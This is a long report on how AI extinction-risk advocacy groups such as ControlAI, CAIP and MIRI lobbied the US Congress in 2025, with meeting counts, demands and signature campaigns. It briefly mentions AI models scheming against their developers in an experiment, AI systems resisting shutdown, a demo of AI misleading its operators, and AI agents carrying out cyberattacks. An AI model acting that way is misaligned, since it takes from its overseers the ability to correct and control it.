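# How Groups Warning of Human Extinction from AI Lobbied the US Congress in 2025

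## The groups, their demands and how Congress hears from outsiders

In 2025 a handful of nonprofits tried to persuade Congress that artificial intelligence could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Their main worry was superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody had built such a system, but several of the largest AI companies were openly trying to. Some of the field's best-known researchers, including Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, had warned that people might lose control of it. The nonprofits met with congressional offices, helped constituents write to those offices, promoted a book and a public statement, and ran opinion polls.

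An extinction-risk advocacy group makes this argument in public and seeks policy to prevent the outcome. Most of the groups also work on catastrophic AI risk, a wider category that covers any mass-casualty or irreversible harm, including a terrorist's use of AI to design a biological weapon. The label fits ControlAI, which talks almost exclusively about extinction, better than Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which works on nearly every kind of AI policy.

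### Nine organisations

Most of the groups are young. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) dates from 2000 and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) from 2014, but the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) launched in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience, according to its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe. ControlAI, which also works in Britain, dates from 2023 too, according to its company profile on Built In. PauseAI says its American counterpart, PauseAI US, registered in California on 24 January 2024. Sneha Revanur started Encode in July 2020, while in high school.

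Their tax status affects what they can ask for and who will pay for it. A 501(c)(3) organisation can offer donors a tax deduction, but it may lobby only within limits and may not back candidates. A 501(c)(4) may lobby freely for its cause and may endorse candidates as long as that is not its main business, but its donors get no deduction. Some advocates run one of each. Daniel Colson directs both the AI Policy Institute, a 501(c)(3) that polls Americans about AI, and the AI Policy Network (AIPN), a 501(c)(4) that lobbies. The institute's fundraising page, Manifund's *Support the AI Policy Institute for AGI preparedness polling and education*, mentions delivering poll results directly to senior policymakers, so the institute can give a legislator a survey as education and AIPN can use the same survey to support a lobbying request.

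| Group | Founded | US tax status | Main demand in 2025 | Main channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 2023 | 501(c)(4) | Global ban on developing superintelligence | Briefings for offices; constituent messages |
| MIRI | 2000 | 501(c)(3) | International halt to the development of more powerful AI | The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
| FLI | 2014 | 501(c)(3), with a 501(c)(4) arm | Ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public wants it | Public statement of October 2025 |
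| PauseAI US | 2024 | 501(c)(3) | Treaty to pause frontier AI | Volunteers who lobby their own representatives |
| CAIP | 2023 | 501(c)(4) | Mandatory audits of the most advanced AI | Meetings with staffers |
| AIPN | Lobbying since early 2024 | 501(c)(4) | Transparency rules and data-centre security | Private dinners with members |
| Encode | 2020 | 501(c)(4) | Transparency rules; no federal block on state AI laws | Coalitions; state bills |
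| Center for AI Safety (CAIS) Action Fund | Parent body 2022 | 501(c)(4) | Export controls and location checks for AI chips | Policy proposals; events for lawmakers and experts |
| ARI | 2023 | 501(c)(4) | Chip export limits, within a broad AI agenda | Coalition letters; in-house policy staff |

### From a global ban to whistleblower protection

ControlAI makes the largest demand. It wants every country to prohibit the development of superintelligence, and it refuses to support measures that would leave the extinction risk in place, such as a moratorium on data centres. In *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*, the group's founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), sets out a plan that begins with raising awareness of the danger. Legislators who understand it would pass national bans. Enough countries would then join to enforce an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, with inspections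 and, if necessary, sanctions.

MIRI, a research institute in Berkeley, California, asks for an international halt. Its technical governance team has studied how governments could detect violations of such an agreement by tracking the location of AI chips, checking that nobody is using them for large training runs, and testing what existing models can do. When Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, announced a domestic bill on AI control in February 2026, MIRI called it a positive sign and repeated that international coordination was necessary.

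The October 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) called for a prohibition that would last until there was broad scientific agreement on safety and strong public support. FLI's earlier requests were more modest. In its response to the Senate's 2024 AI roadmap, it sought legal liability for developers and research money for controls built into chips. PauseAI US seeks a treaty to pause work on frontier AI, the most capable models. In FLI's profile page *Holly Elmore*, the founder of PauseAI US describes a pause that would last until representative oversight was in place. A recruiting notice, *PauseAI US is looking for local group leaders*, also calls for federal and state safeguards. Felix De Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US, thought the group could help most by persuading members of Congress that an international agreement was feasible, because CAIP and others concentrated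 on domestic rules. He also wanted to counter the argument that the United States must beat China to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

CAIP asked for a law that Congress could enact alone. Under its model bill, the Responsible AI Act, private auditors would examine the most advanced AI systems. A small federal office would check the auditors' work and could block a system's release if the audit was inadequate. The largest data centres would have to meet minimum cybersecurity standards and know who their customers were. Wholesalers would have to report any quarter in which they sold at least 100 specialised AI chips. Groups of people who had suffered at least $1 billion in tangible damage from an AI disaster could sue for compensation. The government would also gain emergency powers against a system that was causing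 a catastrophe or escaping human control.

Green-Lowe conceded that a worldwide moratorium would probably protect people better than audits, if it could be enacted and enforced. He left it out because talk of a ban or a pause produced "blank stares" in meetings, which soon ended. Talk of mandatory security audits led to further meetings with more senior staff and to invitations to comment on bills. He also thought audits would make a later pause possible, because the government had no list of the country's data centres and would need months to hire people who could enforce a halt.

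ControlAI's experience partly suggests the opposite. Miotti reports that about half of the British lawmakers his group briefs go on to support its campaign, and the group names extinction in those meetings. But a British parliamentarian risks far less by adding a name to a campaign than an American legislator does by taking on the country's largest companies. For Congress, Miotti gives the number of offices ControlAI had briefed, more than 90 by March 2026, but not how many agreed. Green-Lowe and Miotti were also both appealing to donors when they described how well their methods worked.

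Transparency rules demand less of companies than audits do. AIPN lobbied for transparency rules and data-centre security as guardrails, according to Jeffrey Starr's *Support the AI Policy Network for AGI preparedness lobbying*. Encode won a transparency rule in California, where it sponsored SB 53, a 2025 law that makes frontier developers disclose their safety measures and protects employees who report AI risks. Encode's *Our values and priorities* says that industry lobbyists got a third-party audit requirement removed from the bill, and that Encode then lobbied for the requirement in Illinois, which enacted it in 2026. The Illinois requirement is related to CAIP's central demand.

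Encode's federal work in 2025 was mostly of another kind. Its quarterly report under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, the federal law that makes lobbyists declare their spending and issues, covers a mixture of subjects. For April to June Encode (2025) declared work on:

- AI reliability research at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in the annual defence authorisation act (NDAA);
- risks from weapons of mass destruction in defence procurement;
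- the TAKE IT DOWN Act, against sexual deepfakes;
- preemption, meaning federal law that overrides state law.

The CAIS Action Fund wanted export controls and mandatory technology for verifying the location of advanced AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, enforces export controls. The CAIS Action Fund argues that if the bureau restricts sales broadly, foreign buyers turn to Chinese chips, and if it approves more sales, smugglers divert large numbers of the exported chips. Location checks, it says, would let the bureau approve sales and go after the smugglers. ARI campaigned for the GAIN AI Act, which would require chip sellers to fill American orders before selling advanced chips to countries of concern. *National Security Leaders Urge Congress to Pass GAIN AI Act*, by Chris MacKenzie, describes a letter of support from national security experts,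 including former officials. People can support either measure without believing in superintelligence, which is a large part of the measures' appeal but also makes a vote for one of them weak evidence of concern about extinction.

Of the groups' demands, whistleblower protection would require the least of AI companies. In *CAIP Proposes 2025 AI Action Plan*, the Center for AI Policy pointed out that federal law has dedicated protections for people who report dangers in meat safety, aviation and securities, but none for employees of AI companies. Organisations with no particular interest in superintelligence also supported the demand. In a December 2025 coalition letter, Transparency International U.S. (2025) backed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act and insisted that Congress must never trade such protections for preemption.

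### Extinction talk and the Washington of 2025

The groups differ as much in how they describe the risk as in what they want. ControlAI and MIRI put extinction first. PauseAI US trains volunteers to speak plainly about it to their representatives. AIPN prefers the term "AGI preparedness", but Starr stresses that its lobbyists talk directly about humans losing control, and congress.wiki's summary of its lobbying filings, *AI Policy Network Inc*, includes extreme public-safety risks from "uncontrolled superintelligence".

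The CAIS Action Fund puts national security first. Its sister charity organised a one-sentence statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but the fund's *Action Fund Policy Priorities* starts with American chip manufacturing, on the grounds that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would cripple the US chip supply. Encode is concerned with catastrophe as well as children's online safety and the concentration of power. *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes the group's subjects as current harms, national security concerns and emerging risks.

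Security language had obvious appeal in 2025, when Republicans controlled the House, the Senate and the White House. President Trump cancelled Joe Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and on 23 January he signed another that revoked AI policies he regarded as "barriers to American AI innovation" (text reproduced by CustomsMobile). In July the White House published an AI Action Plan titled "Winning the AI Race". As the National Law Review reported, the plan was to withhold federal money from states with "burdensome" AI regulations but leave them free to pass "prudent" ones. The plan's priorities also included some safety work, such as interpretability research, evaluations and biosecurity, according to the summary in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). But the administration resisted new limits on industry, even those proposed on national security grounds. In September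 its AI adviser, David Sacks, was urging senators to remove the GAIN AI Act from the defence bill, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). Federal politicians also tried throughout the year to stop states from regulating AI, as AI Now Institute's *Fight Against Attempts to Block States from Regulating AI* records, and several of the groups spent much of their time opposing these attempts.

In April 2025 CAIP revised its model bill into what Green-Lowe called a more Republican-friendly scheme, with a larger role for private auditors and less bureaucracy. Its submission for the Action Plan, which it announced in *CAIP Calls for Mandatory National Security Audits in Trump's 2025 AI Action*, presented the audits as a national security measure. Green-Lowe still judged that any binding requirement on American AGI developers was at the very edge of what Congress would discuss, and the group ran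 out of money later that year. By September 2026 OpenAI itself was urging members of Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. AI agents had carried out real cyberattacks by then, so it is hard to credit the change to anyone's lobbying meetings in 2025.

### From a staffer to a vote

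Outside groups usually make their case to Congress through staffers, who handle policy areas for a member or committee and advise on bills. CAIP met most of the staffers responsible for AI policy in both chambers about once a quarter, for half an hour, and Green-Lowe was startled by how many had never heard that AI could pose catastrophic risks. Almost any group can get a meeting or two with a legislative correspondent, a junior aide who mostly answers mail, because offices don't want to offend people by turning them away. Legislative directors, who run a member's policy work, and committee counsels, who help draft bills, are harder to meet but more useful. Groups also hold briefings, which are informational sessions for staff or members that create no official hearing record.

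If the staffer finds the argument worth passing on, the member decides whether to spend time or political capital on it. Most offices want to back only bills that might pass, so staffers constantly asked CAIP what other groups thought of its proposals. AIPN tried to shorten this stage by talking directly to members, typically over private dinners.

A persuaded member can make a statement, write to a company, or introduce a bill alone, but needs a committee to get further. The committee's chair, who always comes from the majority party, largely controls which subjects get a hearing, where witnesses testify and answer questions on the record. The way a hearing is framed can leave outsiders little room. For a January 2026 hearing on the AI Action Plan, the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026) listed one witness, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, and its prepared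 questions were about how to carry out the plan or add to it. Advocates can sometimes raise AI at hearings on related subjects. ARI's president, Brad Carson (2026), did so at a Senate hearing on Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

A bill then needs a markup, where committee members amend it and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. In September 2024 the House Science Committee approved three AI bills that the Federation of American Scientists (2024) had endorsed, on research, economic development and education. After markup, both chambers must pass identical text and the president must sign it. Any bill that has not become law when a two-year Congress ends dies, and its sponsors must start again, as happened to the bills that CAIP had helped edit in 2023 and 2024.

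Advocates therefore look for a bill that Congress will pass anyway. Green-Lowe counted two, the NDAA and the annual spending legislation. CAIP submitted fifteen proposals for them in 2025, some at the invitation of congressional offices. A lesser goal is report language, in which a committee gives an agency instructions that are not in the statute. Encode claims credit for such language in the Senate's defence spending bill for fiscal year 2026, directing DARPA to prioritise research on AI reliability and interpretability.

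The whistleblower bill followed a 2024 open letter in which current and former AI company employees called for a "right to warn" about frontier AI. The letter came after a dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements. Charlie Bullock, a guest on Lawfare's *A Right to Warn*, recalled that it drew political interest almost at once. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, began looking into whether such employees needed protection and later introduced the bill.

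### Reach, response and influence

Suppose a fictional group, Lantern, meets the technology aide to a fictional senator, Ruiz, on 4 March and leaves a two-page memo about AI systems that resist being switched off. Once an email confirms the meeting, Lantern has "reach", meaning a documented contact between a group and an office (one member and that member's staff), even though Ruiz herself may never have heard of Lantern.

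On 20 May Ruiz asks a witness at a hearing whether companies can always shut down their models. Her question is a response, meaning a public act by a legislator after contact. A statement, a bill or a vote would also be a response. Lantern credits the meeting in its next newsletter, but Ruiz might have taken the question from a newspaper, a constituent, a rival group or the committee's own staff. Showing that Lantern influenced her requires evidence that she would otherwise not have asked the question, or would have asked a different one. That she asked it in May, after the contact in March, is very weak evidence. Good evidence would be an email in which the aide asks Lantern to draft the question, or a question that repeats a peculiar mistake from the memo.

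Real cases seldom include an email like that. CAIP endorsed Representative Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, as a candidate, and he later sent AI chief executives a letter sharply questioning their voluntary security commitments. Green-Lowe noticed that it echoed language from CAIP's candidate survey. Shared wording is better evidence of influence than timing, though the commitments were public and other people were asking about them too. Green-Lowe also says that three other offices accepted CAIP's edits to their draft bills, which would clearly be influence. He does not name the offices because that would breach Washington's norms, so outsiders cannot check this.

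## Private meetings, panels and demonstrations for congressional offices

The groups' most direct contact with Congress in 2025 was through private meetings, usually with staffers. Congress publishes no log of these meetings, so nearly everything known about their number and tone comes from the advocates who requested them.

### From a cold email to a follow-up

One of the most detailed public accounts of these meetings is from 2023. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Orpheus and hath (both pseudonyms), describes 50 to 70 meetings that Orpheus held that May and June while working at the Center for AI Safety. He got them by sending one short email to staffers who handled technology policy. It named his employer, briefly described the centre's work, and mentioned that he was preparing a response to a federal consultation on AI accountability. The number of replies impressed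 him. ChatGPT was about six months old, and busy staffers wanted someone to explain it to them. Orpheus doubted that emails on any other subject would have got him so many meetings, and he wasn't sure how long the curiosity would last.

CAIP also held panels and happy hours, largely to meet staffers it didn't yet know. Green-Lowe found that staffers who had read about the group in the news were more willing to meet.

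ControlAI has brought to Washington the persistent approach it used with British parliamentarians. García Martínez, who briefed them for the group between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, describes it in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025). She started with those who had shown an interest in AI, which was slow, and then wrote to others without an introduction. If they didn't answer, she kept writing. She says that nobody got angry with her and some people thanked her. At the end of a meeting, she tried to ask for the name of a colleague who might be interested.

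Orpheus met people in their offices or by video call, mostly legislative assistants or the more junior legislative correspondents. He offered to take questions first, but the staffer usually wanted him to begin. He introduced himself, said that he worked on global security risks from advanced AI, outlined some ideas for regulation and paused for questions. Some staffers asked about extinction. Others asked about deepfakes, or how the government could regulate AI without stifling innovation or losing to China. He met less scepticism than he had expected. Many staffers seemed sincerely concerned that AI could cause extinction and were glad that somebody was working on it, but had no plans to work on it themselves.

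They had little time for it in any case. Green-Lowe once estimated that a staffer works 3,000 hours a year, split among six policy areas, 20 topics within each area, and 25 competing proposals within a topic such as AI. That leaves one hour a year for each proposal, which interruptions reduce to 20 or 30 minutes of actual thought. On the same assumptions, all of them guesses, AI as a whole would get 25 hours. Still, a staffer who really met CAIP for half an hour every quarter gave the group two hours a year, several times what he thought a single proposal would get.

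With so little time, advocates have to choose their opening carefully. García Martínez advises against starting with the bare claim that AI poses an extinction risk, because the listener will ask how, and an unknown campaigner then has to prove it from scratch. Instead, she hands over the one-sentence 2023 statement with its list of signatories, explains who Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are, and points out that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also signed. When parliamentarians suspect the chief executives of exaggerating AI's power to attract investment, she replies that Hinton quit Google to speak about the risks, and that some company employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in equity to do the same.

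She then argues that AI developers should have to demonstrate safety, as other dangerous industries do. Engineers must show that a bridge will carry several times its expected load, and drug companies must complete trials before they can sell a drug. Anyone who disagrees must argue that those industries are overregulated or that AI is different. One difference is that engineers know how to test a bridge, but there is no agreed test that would show a superintelligence to be safe, so a rule modelled on bridges might amount to a ban. ControlAI would welcome a ban, but a legislator who thought she had agreed to some safety standards might not.

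Technical evidence is presented briefly, for example in a video of under two minutes about an experiment in which AI models schemed against their developers' intentions. García Martínez keeps about 80 per cent of her pitch fixed and experiments with the rest. She has encountered a staffer who thought ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes", and a parliamentarian who assumed a company's board would stop any AI system that posed unacceptable risks, because "that is what boards are for!"

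Staffers also expect a visitor to want something specific. Many asked Orpheus whether he had draft legislation. He had brought only ideas for a consultation response, which grew to more than 20 pages, and halfway through the trip he started carrying a one-page summary. CAIP had bill text, as well as smaller requests for offices that wouldn't take up a comprehensive bill. On its web page *CAIP work*, it recommended the "small, lightweight policy proposals" in its 2025 action plan to any office that wanted to act that year. No single office could bring about the global prohibition that ControlAI wants, though a member could publicly endorse it.

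Once his consultation response was finished, Orpheus wrote again to everyone he had met. He also sent personal notes after the best meetings. Staffers are polite to visitors, so he and García Martínez both distrust compliments and look for actions that take some effort, such as making an introduction or offering to sponsor an event. About a tenth of the offices told Orpheus that they were considering a bill of their own or a central part in someone else's. After two months of work, he had found only about four staffers who cared a lot about extinction and could help a bill along, even though Congress was unusually curious about AI at the time. He thought most of the trip's value probably came from finding such people.

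### CAIP's 406 meetings

CAIP did this kind of work continuously. Green-Lowe reported that by May 2025 it had held 406 congressional meetings and hosted 20 events. It had two lobbyists to cover 535 members and about 250 committees and subcommittees. Its government relations staff included a former legislative director to a Republican congressman and a former technology adviser to a Democratic congresswoman from Silicon Valley, so the group was less of an outsider in Washington than its founding volunteers had been.

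The total of 406 meetings is hard to reconcile with Green-Lowe's statement that CAIP met most of the people responsible for AI policy about once a quarter. CAIP was 23 months old, so it had averaged about 53 meetings a quarter. Even if every meeting was part of a quarterly series, CAIP would have been seeing only some 50 people regularly, or fewer than one for every ten offices. Doubling the pace to allow for a slow start gives only about one for every five. Green-Lowe probably meant a core of offices and committees that were active on AI. Focusing on them may well have been the right choice, but hundreds of other offices may have heard from CAIP rarely or never.

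Much of the work also predates 2025, but Green-Lowe gives no breakdown by year. If the 406 meetings were spread evenly over time, about 70 would have taken place between January and early May 2025. The true number may be higher, because CAIP only reached its full staff of ten that January.

CAIP was one of many organisations briefing officials about AI, and others held comparable numbers of briefings. Researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University centre on technology and security, gave hundreds in 2024 alone, according to its *Letter from the Executive Director*. Those briefings were for industry leaders as well as government officials, and CSET does not lobby for a licensing law or warn mainly about extinction.

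Panels let CAIP reach several offices at once. It chose subjects that staffers already cared about, such as music, education or national security, and invited speakers with impressive credentials and differing opinions. Catastrophic risk was often not the main subject. Green-Lowe's theory was that people who looked closely at almost any use of AI would come to see the more threatening risks. Over about two years CAIP held eight such briefings, each with a written report, and counted more than 150 staffers at them, an average of about 19 per briefing. These figures measure contact with CAIP, and a staffer who attended a panel on AI and music may have heard very little about human extinction.

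### The demonstration day of February 2025

CAIP's most ambitious event took place on Monday 24 February 2025 in the Rayburn House Office Building. According to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition*, AI safety research groups from 14 universities presented interactive demonstrations of risks from the latest AI systems. Congressional staffers could try the systems themselves.

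Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, spent half an hour touring the exhibits in the Rayburn building. He is the only member of Congress named in the Center for AI Policy's announcement. The tools on display designed new viruses, produced fake audio recordings of people's voices and misrepresented the deployment of drones. Most of these are examples of what a malicious person could do with AI. The drone exhibit seems closer to the fear that AI systems will mislead the people in charge of them, although the Center doesn't explain in the announcement how it worked. An exhibition of this kind can show staffers that AI is already dangerous in some ways, but it can't demonstrate superintelligence, so the argument about extinction has to be made in conversation.

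CAIP was confident that the day would help motivate Congress to pass legislation, but there is little evidence for this. Foster attended other AI safety events afterwards, and a former CAIP employee thought he had probably left the exhibition slightly more interested than he arrived. He may equally have been interested already, since he chose to come. CAIP has not described a staffer who came with no interest in the subject and whose office later acted on it, which would be stronger evidence.

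### ControlAI's American numbers

ControlAI began briefing congressional offices in mid-2025, at about the time CAIP was running out of money. The figures it has since published appear to disagree. Andrea Miotti (2026) wrote in March that the group had briefed "90+ US congressional offices". On a later page about its American work, ControlAI says it has briefed over 100 members of Congress and staff, but it also gives the figure as "100+ briefings".

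lgonza (2026) and a co-author give the most useful breakdown. They report that the equivalent of about 1.2 full-time staff briefed 18 members of Congress, and staff at more than 90 offices, in about nine months. They declare a conflict of interest because they belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and has ControlAI staff among its founders.

These figures can all be true. A briefing for two aides to the same senator adds two people to one total but only one office to the other. Eighteen members plus at least one staffer from each of 90 offices would be at least 108 people, which fits "over 100", although ControlAI has not said that it counted this way. Roughly 18 American lawmakers would also be consistent with the worldwide total. Miotti reported 279 lawmakers briefed in all countries by March 2026, of whom more than 100 were in Canada and Germany, and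 ControlAI had held a little over 160 meetings in Britain by May. All of these numbers come from ControlAI or its allies, so their agreement shows only that ControlAI's records are consistent.

The staffers came from 90 offices, about 17 per cent of the 535 in Congress. The group briefed 18 members personally, or 3.4 per cent of Congress. If none of those members' offices were among the 90, the share of offices would rise to about 20 per cent.

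None of the three sources gives a figure for the end of 2025, and an estimate depends on when the nine months began. Assuming an even pace, about 65 of the 90 offices fell within 2025 if the period ran from mid-June to mid-March, and about 50 did if it ran from August to early May. The same calculation gives between 10 and 13 members briefed in 2025. A new operation usually starts slowly, so the lower numbers seem likelier to me.

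None of them says how many of the 18 meetings took place in person, either. ControlAI's British total includes video calls, and the American one may too. The pace was fast for such a small staff, at about 100 offices per full-time person per year, compared with some 40 meetings in Britain. But ControlAI's advisers nearly always met the legislators themselves in Britain, while in Washington they mostly met staffers, who are easier to get meetings with.

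### Who gets to see a member

Political scientists have long disagreed about whether money buys this kind of access. Interest groups tend to give to legislators who already agree with them, and legislators like to meet people who agree with them, so donors might get more meetings even if the donations had no effect. Kalla and Broockman avoided this problem by running an experiment, published in 2016 as *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*.

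CREDO Action, a liberal organisation with about 3.5 million members, wanted support for a bill to ban a chemical. It chose the 191 House members of one party who had not yet cosponsored the bill. In each district, it found around a dozen of its members who had donated to political campaigns and were willing to attend a meeting, then asked the legislator's office to arrange one. Researchers put similar legislators in groups of three and randomly assigned whether each office was told that the visitors were donors or only that they were constituents. The visitors were donors in both cases, so only the description differed.

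Senior policy makers made themselves available three to four times more often when the office knew about the donations, even though the visitors were not famous or especially rich. In a summary for the Scholars Strategy Network, the researchers note that ordinary people easily got extra access by calling themselves donors.

However, only 2.4 per cent of offices made the member or chief of staff available to visitors they knew only as constituents, according to a news report quoted on Election Law Blog. Even at three or four times that rate, most donors would still meet someone more junior.

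The experiment has limits, some of which Kalla and Broockman discuss. An office might have taken the mention of donations as a sign that CREDO cared a great deal about the bill. The study covered one party, one chamber and one group, and it measured who attended a meeting, not who changed a vote. In *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez reported a later experiment on how municipalities in five states handled freedom of information requests. They found no evidence that donors had greater access, but clerks who answer records requests have no campaigns to fund, so this does little to undermine the result for Congress.

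If ControlAI wrote to all 535 offices, its personal meetings with 18 members amount to a success rate of 3.4 per cent, slightly above the 2.4 per cent for CREDO's supposed non-donors. If it wrote to 200, the rate is 9 per cent. ControlAI has not said how many offices it approached, so nobody can tell whether its message is unusually effective at getting meetings. Orpheus had results on a similar scale, with 50 to 70 meetings that led to introductions to two members.

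*Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices*, a study of foreign lobbying data, describes legislators as favouring people who can supply the electoral support and policy-relevant information they need. The extinction-risk groups had little electoral support to offer in 2025, but they could explain AI to people who had no time to study it. García Martínez noticed that British parliamentarians, whom technology firms often lobbied about AI's benefits, found it refreshing to hear from someone who wanted to discuss its risks. This kind of advantage shrinks as offices learn more about AI from other people.

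### What a British signature measures

In Britain, ControlAI can count signatures as well as meetings, because it asks each parliamentarian to sign a public statement. lgonza reports that 125 had signed by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. About 48.5 per cent of politicians who did not support the campaign before a briefing signed afterwards, which is the basis for ControlAI's claim that one in two lawmakers it briefs go on to support it.

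The share of people briefed who went on to sign has risen. In mid-May 2025 García Martínez put it at one in three, which would be about 23 of the first 70. If about 78 of the first 160 eventually signed, then about 55 of the next 90 did, or roughly 60 per cent, though the figure would be lower if some of the first 70 signed after mid-May. The advisers had had more practice by then, and each new name makes signing a little safer for the next person.

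The briefings do not seem to account for all the signatures. The 160 meetings produced 78 of the 125, leaving about 47 unexplained. Messages from constituents account for only five to ten signatures, on lgonza's estimate. Most of the 47 presumably came from politicians who signed by email without a meeting or before their meeting started, whom ControlAI excludes from its conversion rate. These supporters help the campaign, but because they needed no persuading, they weaken the case that a 45-minute briefing is what changes a politician's mind.

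The statement's wording matters even more. Its first paragraph says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority. The second praises specialised AI and warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". The third calls for the government to deliver on its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. Signatories therefore endorse a security warning and a promise the government has already made. The statement doesn't mention a ban, and because it attributes the concern about extinction to other people, a politician could sign it without sharing that concern.

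ControlAI asks Congress for a global prohibition, which is much more than it asked of British politicians. Its success rate in Britain is therefore weak evidence of how many American legislators would support the group's actual policy. It is also weaker evidence than it first appears against Green-Lowe's experience that talk of a ban ended meetings, because British politicians were willing to hear about extinction and then support regulation, which is fairly close to what CAIP was asking for.

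A signature is still informative, because it is a public response to a specific request, anyone can check it, and the signatory may have to defend it to colleagues or constituents. Some British signatories have gone further. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the campaign, tabled an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. He drafted it with ControlAI's input, and 11 MPs from three parties sponsored it. The Commons had not considered it when lgonza wrote. Roughly 46 MPs had signed the statement by then, so even in Britain only a minority of the campaign's supporters in the Commons had sponsored the amendment.

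lgonza compares the campaign with eight others and finds it among the fastest at recruiting parliamentarians. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, gained about 45 supporters a year, while ControlAI gained more than 90. But speed of recruitment is a poor guide to legislation. The most successful of the eight in changing the law was Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which won the signatures of 412 MPs and was followed by the Climate Change Act of 2008. Around 200,000 people had written to their MPs, and more than 100 organisations had joined the coalition. ControlAI has also worked mainly on backbenchers. Official records from late 2024 through 2025 show at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with industry or its supporters, and about one with ControlAI.

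ControlAI has published no equivalent list for Congress. Its page about its American work gives the number of briefings and constituent messages, but not the number of supporters. According to lgonza, when the British campaign began in December 2024, only one sitting legislator in the world had signed a statement on AI extinction risk. This was Representative Ted Lieu of California, who signed before ControlAI had briefed anyone in Washington. CAIP obtained a vaguer commitment from two congressional candidates it endorsed, who had pledged to promote AI safety if elected. For most of the American offices that ControlAI briefed, the contact is thus documented but there is no public response.

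### When an office is only being polite

A sceptic could attribute the whole record to politeness, since a member gives up very little by having a junior aide spend half an hour in a meeting. A commenter on *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, who had tried to work on AI policy in Washington in 2018, was harsher, writing that "many staffers are hired for skill at pretending that they're listening." On this view, CAIP's 406 meetings are evidence of its diligence and of the staffers' politeness.

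Green-Lowe concedes that offices humour even unwelcome groups, but he says CAIP's access went well beyond that. Legislative directors and committee counsels met with the group repeatedly and often contacted it for opinions or advice. Some offices accepted its edits to draft bills. He thought the same people would turn to CAIP again if a disaster made Congress consider strong legislation.

This answer is reasonable, because senior aides have less time to spare than junior ones and don't have to start a conversation to be polite. But Green-Lowe doesn't name the aides or say how many there were. Aides who ask for advice also may not follow it. A counsel drafting a bill may ask a dozen organisations for their views, partly to find out who will object.

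Green-Lowe's own account of what Congress wrote during those years gives some reason for doubt. Congress had spent much of the two years before May 2025 on two non-binding reports about AI. He says a few members and many staffers worked hard to get catastrophic risks a full hearing in them, but the final texts did not reflect their views. The words "existential" and "alignment" appeared only in two footnotes, which dismissed existential risk as lacking rigorous evidence. CAIP had held hundreds of meetings by then and had evidently found sympathetic staffers, but those staffers had lost the argument inside Congress.

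Green-Lowe wrote that Congress might do nothing for years, however skilfully advocates presented their case. CAIP aimed to make its proposals familiar enough that legislators would turn to them after a "warning shot", an AI disaster small enough for government to survive. Congress had become alarmed about AI in spring 2023, but he believed the movement had wasted that opportunity because it had neither a concrete policy nor a network in Washington. CAIP spent two years building both. It closed in 2025, so staffers who used to ask for its advice had to go elsewhere when AI agents carried out real cyberattacks the following year.

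## Constituent messages and volunteer visits

Several of the groups also asked ordinary Americans to contact their own representative and senators. Members of Congress need their constituents' votes, so their offices employ staff to read and answer constituents' mail, even about subjects that don't interest the member.

### From a web form to an office's files

People who want to write to Congress about AI can enter their details in the Future of Life Institute's online form, *Contact your Legislators*. The site finds their representative and both senators and composes a message, which they can edit before sending. The institute delivers the message and forwards any replies by email. A similar form from the Center for AI Safety, *Reach Your Officials About AI*, lets people choose the issues they care about most and adapts the text accordingly. ControlAI mails paper letters for people who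 use its *Mail your Congress Members* tool.

PauseAI's volunteers can also phone Congress. According to *Grassroots action workshop*, an event notice, a calling system rings the volunteer, connects them in turn to the Washington offices of their three members of Congress, and suggests a script. Calls made in the evening or at the weekend always reach voicemail, which may suit people who are nervous about talking to a staffer.

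Campaign emails usually reach a congressional office through their own channel. The US House of Representatives' *Communicating with Congress* describes a service through which companies working for advocacy groups deliver mass mail in a standard format that staff can easily recognise. The House keeps this mail separate so that it doesn't overwhelm messages from individuals. The US Senate's *Senate Communicating with Congress Service* does a similar job.

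Staff generally check that the sender lives in the district or state, record the sender's subject and position, and send a standard reply. The member may see only a total count of messages. A reply therefore shows that somebody processed the message, but is little evidence that the member considered it. The political scientist Claire Abernathy argues in *Managing constituent correspondence* that an office's ability to learn from calls, letters and emails depends on how it organises them.

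### ControlAI's message counts

ControlAI has reported by far the most messages of any extinction-risk group. According to Miotti, more than 30,000 people used its tools to send over 160,000 messages to American and British lawmakers between December 2024 and January 2026, or about 5.3 messages each. One use of the tools can produce several messages, since an American who writes to her representative and both senators sends three. If all the users had been American and had written to all three each time, they would have used the tools fewer than two times each on average.

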